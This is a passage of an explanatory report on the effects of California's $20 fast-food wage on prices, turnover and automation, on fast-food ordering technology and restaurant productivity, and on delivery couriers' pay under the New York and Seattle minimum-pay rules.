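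The Berkeley team's new results are similar to its 2024 results for jobs but not for prices, although Reich told Stocktonia (2026) that they were "pretty much the same as before". In the 2024 paper, prices rose 3.7 percent, or about 15 cents on a $4 hamburger, and hourly pay rose 18 percent. The newer paper uses weekly pay and DoorDash prices, which are often higher than at the counter, so the different sources may explain some of the change. Shorter working weeks could also make weekly pay rise less than hourly pay, although the team found little effect on hours in its earlier research.

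*The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger increase. It compares the government's price index for restaurant meals and other food away from home in four Californian metropolitan areas with the same index in 17 areas in other states. By December 2024, prices had risen 3.3 to 3.6 percent more in the Californian areas. Prices of groceries and other things the law didn't apply to had not risen more there, so general inflation in California doesn't explain the difference.

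Only about half of this index is limited-service food, and The Sling argues that the study may attribute price increases at full-service restaurants to the law when they had other causes. The study treats those increases partly as spillovers, because full-service restaurants can charge more when nearby fast food gets more expensive.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the size of the raise. According to Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase*, a blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, the price paper assumes that a 1 percent price rise reduces the amount customers buy by 0.8 percent, and estimates that purchases at limited-service restaurants fell by about 4 percent. That implies fast-food prices rose about 5 percent. But an 11 percent raise adds only about 3.3 percent to costs, so the chains would have raised prices by around one and a half times what the raise cost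 them. Clemens and colleagues suggest that restaurants also changed how they produce food and what quality they offer, which could push prices up further. Something else specific to Californian restaurants may also have raised prices. The true increase for fast food seems likely to be between 1.5 and 5 percent.

Most of the larger figures in the political debate include changes that would have happened without the law. Sierra Daily News' *AB 1228 One Year Later* cites an estimate that fast-food prices rose 14.5 percent in California and 8.2 percent nationally. California's prices would presumably have risen by the national amount anyway, so the law could account for at most the remaining 6.3 percentage points.

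Tabarrok uses the price estimates to argue that fast-food jobs fell 3.2 percent because higher prices cut sales by about 4 percent, and that the cause was "not robots replacing workers. Not today, anyway." The two figures are consistent, but the fall in sales was calculated from the price estimate and an assumption about how customers respond, not measured. If prices rose only 1.5 percent, the same assumption gives a 1.2 percent fall in sales, which would leave most of a 3.2 percent job loss unexplained. Machines and thinner staffing could then each have caused some of it.

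### Fewer people left

Apart from pay itself, the clearest change was in turnover. Before the law, 25 to 30 percent of Californian fast-food workers left their employer each quarter, or roughly 100 to 120 percent a year. Dube finds that the separation rate then fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to the comparison states. For each 1 percent increase in pay, separations fell by an estimated 1.7 to 4.2 percent.

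These responses are large compared with the elasticity of about −1 implied by an earlier study of restaurants by Dube and others. The drop was concentrated among large employers, as were the pay rises. A weak Californian job market would also have discouraged people from quitting small restaurants, so this pattern suggests that the raise caused the drop.

Other evidence also points to lower turnover. Sovich and Hamdi (2025) studied anonymised payroll data from about 5,000 large American employers and found that turnover and hiring both fell in California, with little or no net effect on employment. Restaurants interviewed for a study by the University of California, Santa Cruz (2026) reported annual turnover of 150 to 300 percent before the law and 150 to 200 percent after it.

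The example restaurant's 7 percent raise cost $27,300 a year, and lower turnover recovered about a quarter of that, assuming a separation elasticity of −2. The elasticities for California range from slightly weaker than that to more than twice as strong. The restaurant would therefore lose three to seven fewer people a year and, at $2,000 per departure, save between $5,700 and $14,100, which is at most about half the cost of the raise. Reich cites a much higher replacement cost from Cornell's hotel school, $5,864 per worker. With that figure, the savings would be about 60 to 150 percent of the cost of the raise. The argument that higher wages pay for themselves in fast food thus depends heavily on a replacement cost well above most other estimates.

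A chain that raised pay by itself might see an even bigger fall in turnover. Under AB 1228, all the large chains went to $20 at once, so a worker at Burger King had no new reason to turn down a job at McDonald's. The law did make fast-food jobs more attractive compared with jobs in shops, warehouses and small restaurants.

### Did the law bring in machines?

The most detailed claims about automation come from *Let Them Eat Big Macs®, Crunchwraps®, and Whoppers®* (Owen, Ripley-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with owners and managers along one commercial street in Santa Cruz in late 2024. It compares three chains (Burger King, McDonald's and Taco Bell) with a sushi restaurant, a falafel restaurant and a Brazilian cafe. All three chains had bought ordering kiosks for more than $5,000 each, and Taco Bell took counter orders only by kiosk. The researchers also visited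 a Bay Area Burger King where software took drive-through orders by voice. Its manager said the system was meant to replace one worker, and the owner was preparing to install it elsewhere after a two-month trial.

One franchise owner cut average daily staff hours at their Burger King restaurants from 61 in October 2023 to 48 a year later, a drop of 21 percent. The owner also ended most overtime and raised menu prices. Another owner planned to close the worst-performing tenth of their restaurants within two years.

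For a later report, Stephen Owen, an economics lecturer, and a team of students visited more than 100 outlets in Santa Cruz and the Central Valley. They concluded that chains were testing and installing kiosks, apps, voice ordering and assembly machines to reduce their need for labour. The CalMatters opinion column *California's $20 fast food wage yields higher prices, fewer jobs, more automation* described the report as the independent evaluation that the debate had lacked.

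The visits show that Californian chains were using more machines and cutting hours after the law, but without restaurants outside California for comparison, they don't show that the law was the reason. Kiosks and ordering apps were spreading in other states too, and some of the report's examples are national company projects. Chipotle announced its avocado machine in July 2023, two months before the governor signed AB 1228. Nearby independent restaurants are a poor comparison, because a family falafel restaurant, for example, probably wouldn't have bought kiosks at any wage.

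The 21 percent cut in hours can't be typical either. If restaurants across the state had cut hours that much by shedding staff, employment would have fallen far more than 3.5 percent. Shortening everyone's week instead would have left weekly pay slightly lower even with a full 25 percent raise, but Reich and Sosinskiy found it 11 percent higher. The study that found the 21 percent cut also doesn't separate hours saved by machines from hours lost to slower sales or to shifts with fewer workers.

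Sierra Daily News reports that 89 percent of restaurants in the state cut employees' hours to offset costs. That figure counts small cuts the same as large ones, so it doesn't show how many hours workers lost. Hi-Auto, which sells a voice-ordering system, said that interest in its product had soared since April 2024. That may be true, but the company has a commercial reason to say so, and interest doesn't show how many restaurants installed the system.

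Reich objects that the Santa Cruz work lacks quantitative evidence. Owen and colleagues complain that Berkeley's 2024 paper never mentions automation. Both criticisms are fair. The employment studies have good comparison groups but no data on equipment, and the Santa Cruz reports describe equipment without a comparison group. The Cato Institute's *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, a short version of the first employment paper, ends with a list of the law's effects that still need study, which includes hours, closures, benefits and work effort, but not machines.

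With payroll charges of 10 percent, the raise from $16 to $20 increased the cost of an hour of minimum-wage labour from $17.60 to $22. A $5,000 kiosk would then pay for itself in a year if it saved 37 minutes of paid work a day, down from 47 minutes at the old wage. Installation and software would raise both figures. But owners who expected to save an hour a day already had good reason to buy a kiosk at $16, and those who expected to save ten minutes still had little reason at $20. The law may have moved some purchases forward by a year or two without changing many decisions.

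The raise matters more for an expensive machine. If the $60,000-a-year fry robot also saves $2,400 a year in recruiting and training, it breaks even by replacing about 9 hours of work a day at a $16 wage, but only 7.2 hours at $20. Lower turnover hardly weakens this incentive. If turnover falls by a fifth, the robot saves $480 less a year and has to replace only about four more minutes of work a day. Fry robots would therefore be better evidence than counter kiosks that the raise led to automation.

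No published study appears to have counted either kind of machine before and after April 2024 in both California restaurants and comparable ones elsewhere. The chains could supply most of the data for such a study. A company with restaurants on both sides of the Nevada border knows when each one got its kiosks and how many hours it scheduled every week. Researchers could also compare chains that have slightly more than 60 locations with chains that have slightly fewer, since they buy similar equipment but only the larger ones had to pay $20. They would need to follow the chains for several years, because owners who respond to the law by designing new restaurants to need fewer workers will take time to open them.

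## What has taken over work in fast-food restaurants: machines, software or customers?

Since 2020, customers have taken over more fast-food work than robots have. They enter many of their own orders on phones and screens, and more of them take their food out, so staff have fewer tables to clear. Software has begun taking orders at the drive-through, usually with a worker ready to step in. The best-known robots for frying food and filling bowls are used in only a few dozen American restaurants.

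### Ordering on screens and phones

An ordering screen, or kiosk, takes the order and the payment, but staff still cook, pack and hand over the food. An app does the same on the customer's own phone, so the restaurant doesn't need to buy a screen. Kiosks are cheap compared with other restaurant machines, and those in Santa Cruz could pay for themselves in a year by saving well under an hour of work a day.

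McDonald's planned to have its staff serve customers at their tables when it introduced ordering kiosks. In November 2016 it announced both changes for all 14,000 of its US restaurants, according to Fortune (2016).

Restaurant Business' *An increasingly digitized fast-food industry looks to improve hospitality* describes a remodelled McDonald's in Chicago where the front counter has room for one order-taker and delivery drivers collect food from lockers by the door. But at lunch plenty of workers were in the dining room, carrying orders to tables and helping people use the kiosks. Staff visited one group of diners at least four times, though two of the group worked at McDonald's headquarters, so other customers may get less attention.

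Kiosks can also add work in the kitchen, because they offer fries or a dessert with every order. Newser's *Fast-Food Kiosks Didn't Usher in the Future Some Feared* (2024) summarises a CNN report that found kiosks sometimes gave staff more to do. Shake Shack's chief executive, Robert Lynch, said employees don't always prioritise selling extras.

Kiosks probably increase sales by less than they appear to. Robert Byrne of Technomic, a restaurant research company, told Restaurant Business that people spend more at a kiosk than at the counter, but kiosk orders come from larger parties and from customers who already know the menu. Technomic also finds that ordering at a kiosk takes longer on average than ordering from a person. An owner may not mind unless a queue forms, since the restaurant doesn't pay for the customer's time.

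Some owners want kiosks to reduce payroll. Wendy's and other chains argue that kiosks can lower labour costs, according to the Miami Herald, which criticised Wendy's for removing the option of ordering from a person. Restaurant Business reported that Greg Flynn, chief executive of the franchise owner Flynn Restaurant Group, told an industry conference that fast food would have no human order-takers in ten years. He said guests love ordering without talking to people, and that the change is "gonna save our P&Ls" (profit-and-loss statements).

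### Voice ordering at the drive-through

Most of McDonald's sales come through the drive-through, where a kiosk is little help. Voice-ordering software recognises what the driver says, matches it to the menu, suggests extras and sends the order to the kitchen. If the software can't handle an order, a worker takes over.

McDonald's began testing voice ordering in 2021. It sold the technology to IBM and then worked with the company until ending the partnership in 2024. *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* (Morris, 2024) reports that more than 100 restaurants had used the system by then. Customers had posted videos of badly wrong orders. Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot* blames immature technology, and notes that one system would have to handle the dialects and ordering habits of customers at about 13,600 American restaurants.

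Taco Bell also reconsidered its plans for AI ordering at the drive-thru, after the software had processed more than two million orders and one man had ordered 18,000 waters. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) concluded that, for the moment, only people could do the job. But in 2026 Taco Bell expanded its test to 900 restaurants, and McDonald's started again with Archy, a voice assistant it developed with Google.

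| Chain | Scale in 2026 | How often staff step in |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's | 5 restaurants in June | about 10 percent of orders, in the chain's own test |
| Checkers and Rally's | 1.1 million orders a month | half as often as in January |
| Taco Bell | 900 restaurants | 60 percent of orders, for Taco Bell, Burger King and Wendy's together |

The 60 percent comes from mystery shoppers who visited the three chains for *QSR Magazine*. Their visits are a better guide to ordinary use than a company's test at five restaurants. According to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026), the software finished the other 40 percent alone, twice the previous year's share. That is a large improvement for one year.

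Complex reports that McDonald's system completed roughly 90 percent of orders without human help, while *McDonald's bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover* (Durbin, 2026) gives 90 percent as its accuracy. These measures differ because an order that no worker touched can still be wrong. Complex also reports more than one million transactions during testing. At five restaurants, that would be 200,000 each, or about 550 a day for a year. Either the test began long before June, when The Washington Times (2026) reported the five locations, or the million includes transactions elsewhere. *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) reports that McDonald's was still testing Archy in October.

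The Checkers and Rally's figures are large in total but modest for each restaurant. The chain plans to have voice ordering at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. If all 360 already had it, 1.1 million orders a month would be about 100 a day at each one, and more if fewer had it. At a minute per order, 100 orders would take less than two hours, spread across the day. The halving of staff interventions is also hard to judge without a starting level, since it could be a fall from 60 to 30 percent of orders or from 10 to 5.

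At a busy McDonald's the saving could be much larger. Ian Borden, the chief financial officer, said Archy could eventually save at least 50 hours of labour a week in a typical restaurant, or about seven hours a day. That is plausible for a drive-through with some 430 one-minute orders a day, but only if nobody has to stand by to take over. If 10 percent of orders needed help, a worker would have to step in 43 times a day and could probably fill drinks in between. The restaurant would still need an order-taker if the share were 60 percent.

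If every American McDonald's cut those 50 hours from its payroll, workers would lose 680,000 hours a week. That equals about 27,000 jobs at 25 hours a week, or 0.7 percent of the country's fast-food and counter workers. But Borden said the company doesn't intend to reduce staffing. It wants employees to spend the time on hospitality or on tasks such as breading chicken by hand.

Archy is one part of a larger expense. McDonald's wants American franchisees to spend an extra $800,000 per restaurant over time on new kitchens, equipment and remodelling, on top of the $450,000 they may already spend each decade. The company will pay a portion. Borden expects the efficiency gains to improve the average restaurant's cash flow by about $100,000 a year, so recovering the full $800,000 would take eight years. Cutting 50 hours a week at a $15 wage would save about $43,000 a year. An owner who keeps those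 hours for table service would need extra sales to make up for the lost savings. Littman (2026) reports in *McDonald's navigates pushback over Next initiatives* that franchisees have objected to the cost of the remodels.

Chick-fil-A's chief executive, Andrew Cathy, said the chain would use AI behind the scenes but keep people, rather than voice software, taking drive-through orders. Many of them stand outside with tablets and direct the cars. Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurants, told Sataua that talking to a person makes the wait more tolerable. He had recently phoned a pizzeria to order one pizza, half pepperoni and half plain, and the AI assistant insisted that he wanted two. He couldn't easily reach a person, so he went to the restaurant.

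### Robots at the fryer

Flippy, a robot arm made by Miso Robotics, started out flipping burgers in 2017 and moved to the fryer two years later. The current version fries and portions more than 40 foods. Miso says the robot reduces the number of times staff handle the machinery by 90 percent and doubles the output of a short-order cook. Workers still have to keep it supplied, pack the food and clean up.

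At the end of 2025, Miso had 14 Flippy robots at two companies, White Castle and Insert Coin, according to Rogelberg. About two years earlier, it had reported 17. White Castle once said it wanted Flippy in a third of its 350 restaurants, which would be about 117 at that chain alone. Miso's partnerships with CaliBurger and Panera have ended.

Seventeen robots at $5,000 a month would bring in about $1 million a year, but Miso's net revenue in 2024 was about $385,000, which is what six or seven robots would bring in at that price. Some customers must have paid less or used the machine for only part of the year. The $5,000 may also be a newer price.

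Miso's revenue fell by 22 percent in 2024, though its chief executive, Rich Hull, called demand "massive" and said revenue was flat because the company was developing its third version. He also said that an arm that cost $80,000 to make five years ago now costs 80 percent less, or about $16,000. A restaurant paying $60,000 a year in rent would cover that in just over three months. Most of the rent must therefore go toward other things, such as the rest of the fry station, installation, software, repairs and profit, so even a free arm might not lower the rent much.

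Other kitchen robots have also been used only briefly. Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan, used an industrial robot arm to prepare dishes. It closed within a year and became Counter Service, a sandwich shop that relies more on people. Many new restaurants close, so the robot may not have been the reason, but the owners didn't build Counter Service around it.

### Five hundred bowls an hour

The machine with the strongest reported performance is the Infinite Kitchen, which assembles salads and grain bowls. A turntable moves each bowl under dispensers that drop in the ingredients the customer ordered. PYMNTS's *Wonder's Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026) reports that the machine can make 500 bowls an hour, while a worker makes 30 to 45.

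In late 2025, the salad chain Sweetgreen sold the business to Wonder, a meal company run by Marc Lore, for about $186 million. Sweetgreen called the sale part of a return to profitability. It kept using the machines, which were already in more than 20 of its restaurants. Wonder planned to test a machine in Manhattan in 2026 and to install 50 to 100 in 2027.

The speeds imply that one machine replaces 11 to 17 people, but a restaurant has that many people filling bowls only if it sells 500 bowls an hour. Suppose it sells about 500 a day, and each worker can make 40 an hour:

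| Time of day | Hours | Bowls an hour | Workers needed | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | 2 | 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Dinner | 2 | 75 | 2 | 4 |
| Rest of the day | 8 | 19 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | – | – | 18 |

The machine could fill the whole day's orders in an hour, but customers want their food at lunchtime. So a machine that made 100 bowls an hour would remove the same amount of work here as one that made 500.

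The restaurant also cannot save all 18 hours. If one person has to refill the dispensers and hand over bowls throughout the day, the saving falls to six hours, worth about $36,000 a year at a $15 wage. The machine has to cost less than that per year unless it also increases sales. Lore says it makes no errors, which would mean fewer remade meals.

Wonder can use more of the machine's capacity because the same machine makes burrito bowls, salads and poke bowls, and a kitchen selling all three gets more orders. But all three sell mostly at lunch and dinner, so the machine would still be idle for much of the day.

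### Cleaning and the manager's office

Cleaning is a large part of the job, but the big chains have announced little about automating it. According to Durbin, the McDonald's programme includes software for inventory and scheduling, and scales that help check whether an order is complete. The scales are in 10,000 restaurants worldwide, and McDonald's expects to have them in 20,000 by 2028. ArchIQ, the wider system that includes Archy, also monitors equipment.

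This software mostly saves managers' time. A manager who no longer counts boxes or writes the rota by hand may spend more time with customers. Staff still have to clean the fryers, and cleaning work has shrunk mainly in the dining room, because fewer customers eat there.

### More food sold by almost the same staff

From 1992 to 2019, American restaurants and bars sold roughly the same amount of food and drink per employee, after adjusting for inflation. *The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants* (Goolsbee, Syverson and colleagues, 2025) uses official statistics to show that this figure rose by about 15 percent during the pandemic and stayed there. Compared with 2015–19, sales were up about 20 percent and the number of employees about 5 percent. Employees worked an average of 25.1 hours a week in 2022–24, slightly less than before the pandemic.

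If the example restaurant with 20 staff had followed this pattern, it would now employ 21 people. At the old rate of sales per worker, it would have needed 24, so it would have created three fewer jobs without laying anyone off.

Goolsbee and colleagues ruled out some explanations for the productivity gain. The gain outlasted the slump in demand. Restaurants hadn't become larger, since the average one had 19.0 employees in 2019 and 17.9 in 2022. Hidden price rises weren't the main cause, because customer visits per employee rose as well as sales per employee.

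#### What the phones recorded

The researchers used location data from mobile phones whose owners had agreed to share it. On an average day, the data showed nearly 17 million of these phones at restaurants. The researchers matched the visits to card payments at more than 100,000 limited-service restaurants from 2019 to 2022. They assumed that any phone that stayed over four hours belonged to a worker on a shift, and that the rest belonged to customers.

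Before the pandemic, about half of customer visits lasted ten minutes or less. By the end of 2022 the share was over 60 percent. The researchers then estimated, for each restaurant and month:

log of sales per worker = restaurant average + national average for that month + effects of the shares of short, medium and longer visits

The two averages serve the same purpose here as in the comparison of tight and slack states. Sales per worker grew unusually fast at restaurants where visits became unusually short. Applying the estimates to the change in visit length between 2019 and April 2022 gives a productivity rise of 11.3 percent, which is most of the official increase.

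Their published coefficients also show where the 11.3 percent comes from. The share of visits lasting up to ten minutes rose by 8.1 percentage points, and longer visits fell by the same amount:

| Visits that fell as a share of the total | Fall, in percentage points | Productivity gain for each point | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 minutes | 2.3 | 0.62 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 21 to 60 minutes | 4.5 | 0.94 percent | 4.2 percent |
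| 1 to 4 hours | 1.3 | 4.28 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Total, with rounding | 8.1 | – | 11.2 percent |

Half of the implied gain therefore depends on a small fall in visits of more than an hour. Few customers stay in a fast-food restaurant for two hours, and some of the phones recorded on these long visits probably belonged to workers on short shifts. A restaurant that cut its staff would then seem to have fewer long customer visits and higher sales per worker, even if its customers behaved as before. Two checks reduce this concern but don't remove it. In separate scheduling records, only about 10 percent of restaurant shifts were shorter than four hours, and the results held when the researchers counted anyone who stayed over two hours as staff.

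The phone data have other faults. In May 2022 a supplier changed its privacy processing, which abruptly cut the number of recorded customers and increased the share of phones that appeared to belong to workers. Monthly growth in the phone-based count of workers also correlates only moderately with official employment growth (0.63). The sample consists of chain restaurants, which opened and closed less often than restaurants in general. These faults make the explanation for the 15 percent rise less certain, but they don't affect the rise itself, which comes from official sales and payroll figures.

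Goolsbee and colleagues think the shorter visits were mainly due to takeout and delivery. Separate phone records support this, since use of delivery apps surged at the same time and stayed high. The researchers doubt that faster service contributed, because visits of 11 to 20 minutes didn't become less common when very short visits first jumped. The 11-to-20-minute visits had become somewhat less common by April 2022, though, so faster kitchens may have played a part later.

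#### The work that customers took home

A customer who takes a meal home wipes their own table and throws away the packaging. The restaurant sells the same burger without having to keep a seat free or clean up afterwards, so its staff can serve more people. The customer, not a machine, has taken over this work, and official productivity statistics don't count that unpaid time.

The saving is smaller in fast food than in a restaurant with waiters, because fast-food customers already carried their own trays and the staff had few dishes to wash. Delivery doesn't shift much more work out of the restaurant, since the courier mostly makes a trip the customer would otherwise have made.

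The productivity gains implied by the change in visit times differ a lot between chains. They are 22 to 23 percent at McDonald's, Wendy's and Burger King, 22 percent at Starbucks, and 14 percent at Chick-fil-A, but only 4 percent at Domino's and 2 percent at Pizza Hut. The small gains at the pizza chains make sense if takeout is the cause, since pizza chains already sold most of their food to people who ate it elsewhere.

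#### Could digital ordering be part of the same change?

Phone apps have very likely taken over some of the work of taking orders. Somebody who orders on an app on the way to the restaurant may spend three minutes inside instead of twelve, and no worker has to take the order. In the phone records, this customer looks the same as one who orders at the counter and leaves with a bag. Goolsbee and colleagues have no data on how customers ordered, so they can't separate the labour saved on taking orders from the labour saved on looking after tables.

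In the example restaurant, ordering screens saved 50 of 500 weekly hours. Selling the same amount of food in 450 hours raises sales per hour by 11 percent, about as much as the phone study attributes to shorter visits. The 50 hours are only an illustration, but they show that digital ordering could produce a gain of that size without removing an implausible amount of work.

Kiosks alone are unlikely to have caused the jump in productivity in early 2021. McDonald's announced its national rollout more than three years before the pandemic, and industry productivity was still flat in 2019. Other chains were slower to adopt kiosks. Restaurant Business' *Fast food chains, and their customers, embrace the kiosk* describes a Burger King prototype with kiosks that "went nowhere", though the chain later began testing them in the US. Phone ordering fits the timing better, because it grew together with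 takeout. Voice software and fry robots hardly fit, since voice ordering was still in its first trials when productivity jumped.

Chick-fil-A kept people at the drive-through and still had an implied gain of 14 percent. It also sells through an app, so digital ordering may have contributed. A chain could settle the question with its own records by comparing restaurants where app orders grew with restaurants where ordinary takeout grew by the same amount, and seeing which group reduced hours per meal more.

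### Putting staff back in front of customers

In 2026 several large chains decided they had lost too much contact with customers. Chris Kempczinski, McDonald's chief executive, told its restaurants in June that automation leaves "fewer opportunities for guests to connect with crew", so the remaining contacts have to be better (Kempczinski (2026), in *Our Next Era of Growth & Productivity*). In September, Hindustan Times' *America's Fast-Food Chains Are Making a Big Pivot* (2026), reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that McDonald's and Burger King were increasing hospitality training and quoted the complaint that "our restaurants seem rushed, impersonal, sterile."

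McDonald's new training includes tasting a perfectly cooked Big Mac and practising more pleasant conversations with customers. Burger King (2026) says it created the Your Way Champion role after thousands of people called or texted a number for its president, Tom Curtis. The champions are supposed to talk to customers and solve their problems. But the role is a new version of the restaurant manager's job, according to QSR Web's *Burger King introduces new manager role, Whopper guarantee policy* (2026), so it doesn't necessarily add anyone to the shift.

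Burger King also announced a drive to hire 60,000 people, and Curtis said it wanted staff who were "genuinely friendly", according to WTXL. The drive could mostly replace workers who leave rather than add jobs. At the example restaurant's turnover of 24 departures a year, 2,500 restaurants would need 60,000 hires a year just to keep the same number of staff.

Starbucks has gone further by adding workers at its busiest times. Sales at its existing shops had fallen for eight quarters before the change and have risen in every quarter since, according to Restaurant Business. The company also made its cafes more comfortable and had baristas write more messages on cups, so the extra staff may not explain all of the growth. Starbucks is still a good test of the takeout explanation, because its customers' visits had shortened as much as those at the burger chains, and it is now paying for more labour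 while encouraging people to stay.

The chains have a commercial reason to think service matters. Among the 160 large restaurant brands that Technomic scores on customer service, sales at the top fifth grew by an average of 11 percent in 2025, while sales at the bottom 25 fell by 0.3 percent. This doesn't prove that better service raises sales, because a growing chain can more easily afford enough staff, and a failing one may cut shifts until service suffers. But it is fairly clear that customers dislike the alternatives. In Technomic's data, AI at the drive-through is their least favorite way to order, and kiosks are their second least favorite.

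All of these chains still plan to use software. McDonald's wants Archy to take orders while employees serve tables, and other chains are extending their own voice systems. Apart from Starbucks, the chains have announced new training, titles and duties rather than more paid hours. Crew members may therefore enter fewer orders and talk to customers more, with the same number of people on the shift. That could make the job better or more tiring, since dealing with unhappy customers was already one of its hardest parts.

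## How did pay for delivery work change after 2020?

The labour shortage after 2020 raised cooks' wages much more than app couriers' pay. Almost anyone with a phone and a bike or car can join a delivery app, and most apps pay nothing for the time a courier spends waiting for an order. New York City and Seattle have since set minimum pay for couriers by law. Hourly earnings in New York have more than doubled, but the most careful study of Seattle found that experienced couriers earned no more than before.

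### One hour from gross to net

An app pays a base amount for each order, and the customer may add a tip. Before accepting, the courier usually sees the pickup and drop-off points, the estimated time and distance, and the total pay. On most apps this total includes the tip, so a customer who offers a large tip upfront can get an order picked up sooner. Tips made up 52 to 62 percent of pay per order on the main delivery apps in Washington State in late 2023, compared with about 12 percent for ride-hailing (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025, *Delivering Higher Pay*).

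After a drop-off, often on a residential street, the courier drives back towards the restaurants unpaid. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) shows what this does to an average hour logged in to an app:

| One hour online in Seattle, 2024 to mid-2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base pay from the app | $23.93 |
| Vehicle costs for about 9 miles | −$6.02 |
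| Payroll taxes, insurance, phone and other costs | −$1.93 |
| Net pay before tips | $15.98 |
| Tips and bonuses | +$4.00 |
| Net pay | $19.98 |

The courier spent about 34 minutes of that hour on orders. Counting only those minutes and the miles driven during them, base pay came to $30.12 an hour, nearly twice the $15.98 for the full hour. Much of the disagreement about courier pay comes from whether people count all of a courier's time or only the time spent on orders. The vehicle costs assume a car, so they are too high for someone on an e-bike.

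A parcel driver on a company's payroll earns an hourly wage for the whole shift, including time at the depot, and normally drives the company's van. A pizza driver employed by a restaurant also earns a wage on slow evenings, though many use their own cars and rely on tips. Both employers pay their drivers during quiet hours, whereas couriers who work through an app usually lose income when there are few orders.

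### Why higher pay per order may not last

A courier's hourly earnings, before costs, are:

hourly earnings = pay per order × orders per hour

Suppose 100 couriers share 200 orders an hour at $10 an order, so each courier earns $20 an hour. The app raises its pay to $12.50 an order, and hourly earnings rise to $25. More people then log in. Once 125 couriers share the same 200 orders, each delivers 1.6 orders an hour and earns $20 again, although the app now pays out $2,500 an hour instead of $2,000. If the app also raises customers' fees and orders fall to 180 an hour, about 112 couriers are enough to bring hourly earnings back to $20.

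Economists call it free entry when nothing limits how many workers can join. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle found that after Uber raised pay per trip, drivers' waits grew until their hourly earnings fell back to where they had started. In the model that An and colleagues use, a minimum payment per order raises hourly earnings only if something limits entry and demand for couriers falls by less than 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in pay. A restaurant limits entry by hiring only as many workers as it needs. If a raise brings in 50 applicants for two vacancies, the restaurant hires two, and the other 48 don't take any hours from them.

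A labour shortage should still help couriers a little. When warehouses and shops pay more, some couriers leave, and the others wait less for each order. But the app may not need to raise its rates, and people who deliver because they can't work fixed shifts can't take the better warehouse jobs.

In New York, couriers' earnings fell while restaurant wages were rising. *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup* (2026), a paper by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group whose members include DoorDash and Uber, puts average earnings at $13.40 an hour with tips in early 2022. By the summer of 2023 they had fallen to $10.48, according to city data. Deliveries had grown by about 5 percent and waiting time by 37 percent. An hour logged in to two apps counts as two hours in the data, so some of the extra waiting may come from couriers running more apps at once. The prospect of a legal minimum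 may also have attracted new couriers.

### More couriers, and how long they stay

App-based delivery work grew sharply around the start of the pandemic, partly because drivers switched from carrying passengers to making deliveries, according to research based on tax data that An and colleagues cite. By 2023, Census Bureau figures showed 38,993 self-employed couriers in Washington State.

Many couriers don't stay long. Of the people who delivered in Seattle in a given quarter of 2024, 39.6 percent did not deliver in the next one. By comparison, 25 to 30 percent of Californian fast-food workers left their employer each quarter before the $20 wage. The courier figure includes people taking a break, though, and 9.2 percent of Seattle's couriers in the spring of 2025 had come back after missing at least a quarter. Over 18 months, 92,801 people delivered in the city, while an average quarter had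 about 34,600.

New York has similar turnover. A September 2026 settlement with DoorDash covers more than 260,000 couriers (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026), although only about 70,000 people deliver for the city's restaurant apps in a typical week. An app with plenty of couriers has little reason to pay more to keep them, because it doesn't have to train a replacement or leave a shift empty when one quits.

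Couriers nationwide were working substantially longer hours by late 2025 but earning less per hour and per order, according to Food On Demand's summary of a 2026 report by Gridwise, whose app tracks gig workers' earnings. Gridwise's users deliver more than the average courier, so the trend could be different among occasional couriers.

### New York makes the apps pay for waiting

New York City adopted a minimum pay rate for app delivery workers in June 2023, but the apps challenged it in court, and the city didn't start enforcing it against Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub until that December. The rate doesn't include tips. It reached $21.44 an hour in April 2025 and was $22.13 by July 2026, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January*.

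An app can meet the rule in two ways. Under the standard method, with *R* as the hourly rate:

each courier's pay ≥ R × that courier's time on trips

all couriers' pay combined ≥ R × (their time on trips + their time on call)

Under the alternative method, the app pays each courier at least R ÷ 0.60 for time on trips and nothing extra for waiting. When R is $22.13, that is $36.88 an hour. The two methods cost the same if couriers spend 60 percent of their time on trips. At 80 percent, the standard method costs $22.13 for each hour online and the alternative costs $29.51. At 50 percent, the alternative costs only $18.44, so with few exceptions the city allows it only when couriers spend at least 53 percent of their time on trips.

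An app using the standard method therefore has to pay for extra couriers even if they deliver nothing. But the guarantee for waiting time is an average across all couriers, so someone who waits much longer than the others can still make less than $22.13 per hour online.

NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2025) compares the last full quarter before enforcement with the spring of 2025:

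| New York restaurant apps | July–September 2023 | April–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| App pay per hour | $5.05 | $21.04 |
| Tips per hour | $5.43 | $2.99 |
| Share of time online spent waiting | 56 percent | 20 percent |
| Deliveries per hour | 1.41 | 2.54 |
| Deliveries per week | 2.63 million | 3.27 million |
| Customer fees per delivery | $4.92 | $6.98 |
| Restaurant fees per delivery | $5.14 | $5.66 |
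| Couriers making a trip each week | 75,865 | 71,404 |
| Couriers online without making a trip | 31,066 | 2,446 |

Shorter waits account for much of the gain in hourly pay. Apps paid $8.28 per delivery in 2025, up from $3.58. If couriers had still made 1.41 deliveries an hour, apps would have paid them $11.67 an hour instead of $21.04. In 2022, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection projected that deliveries would rise from 1.6 to 2.5 an hour, close to the rate of about 2.5 implied by the 2025 pay figures.

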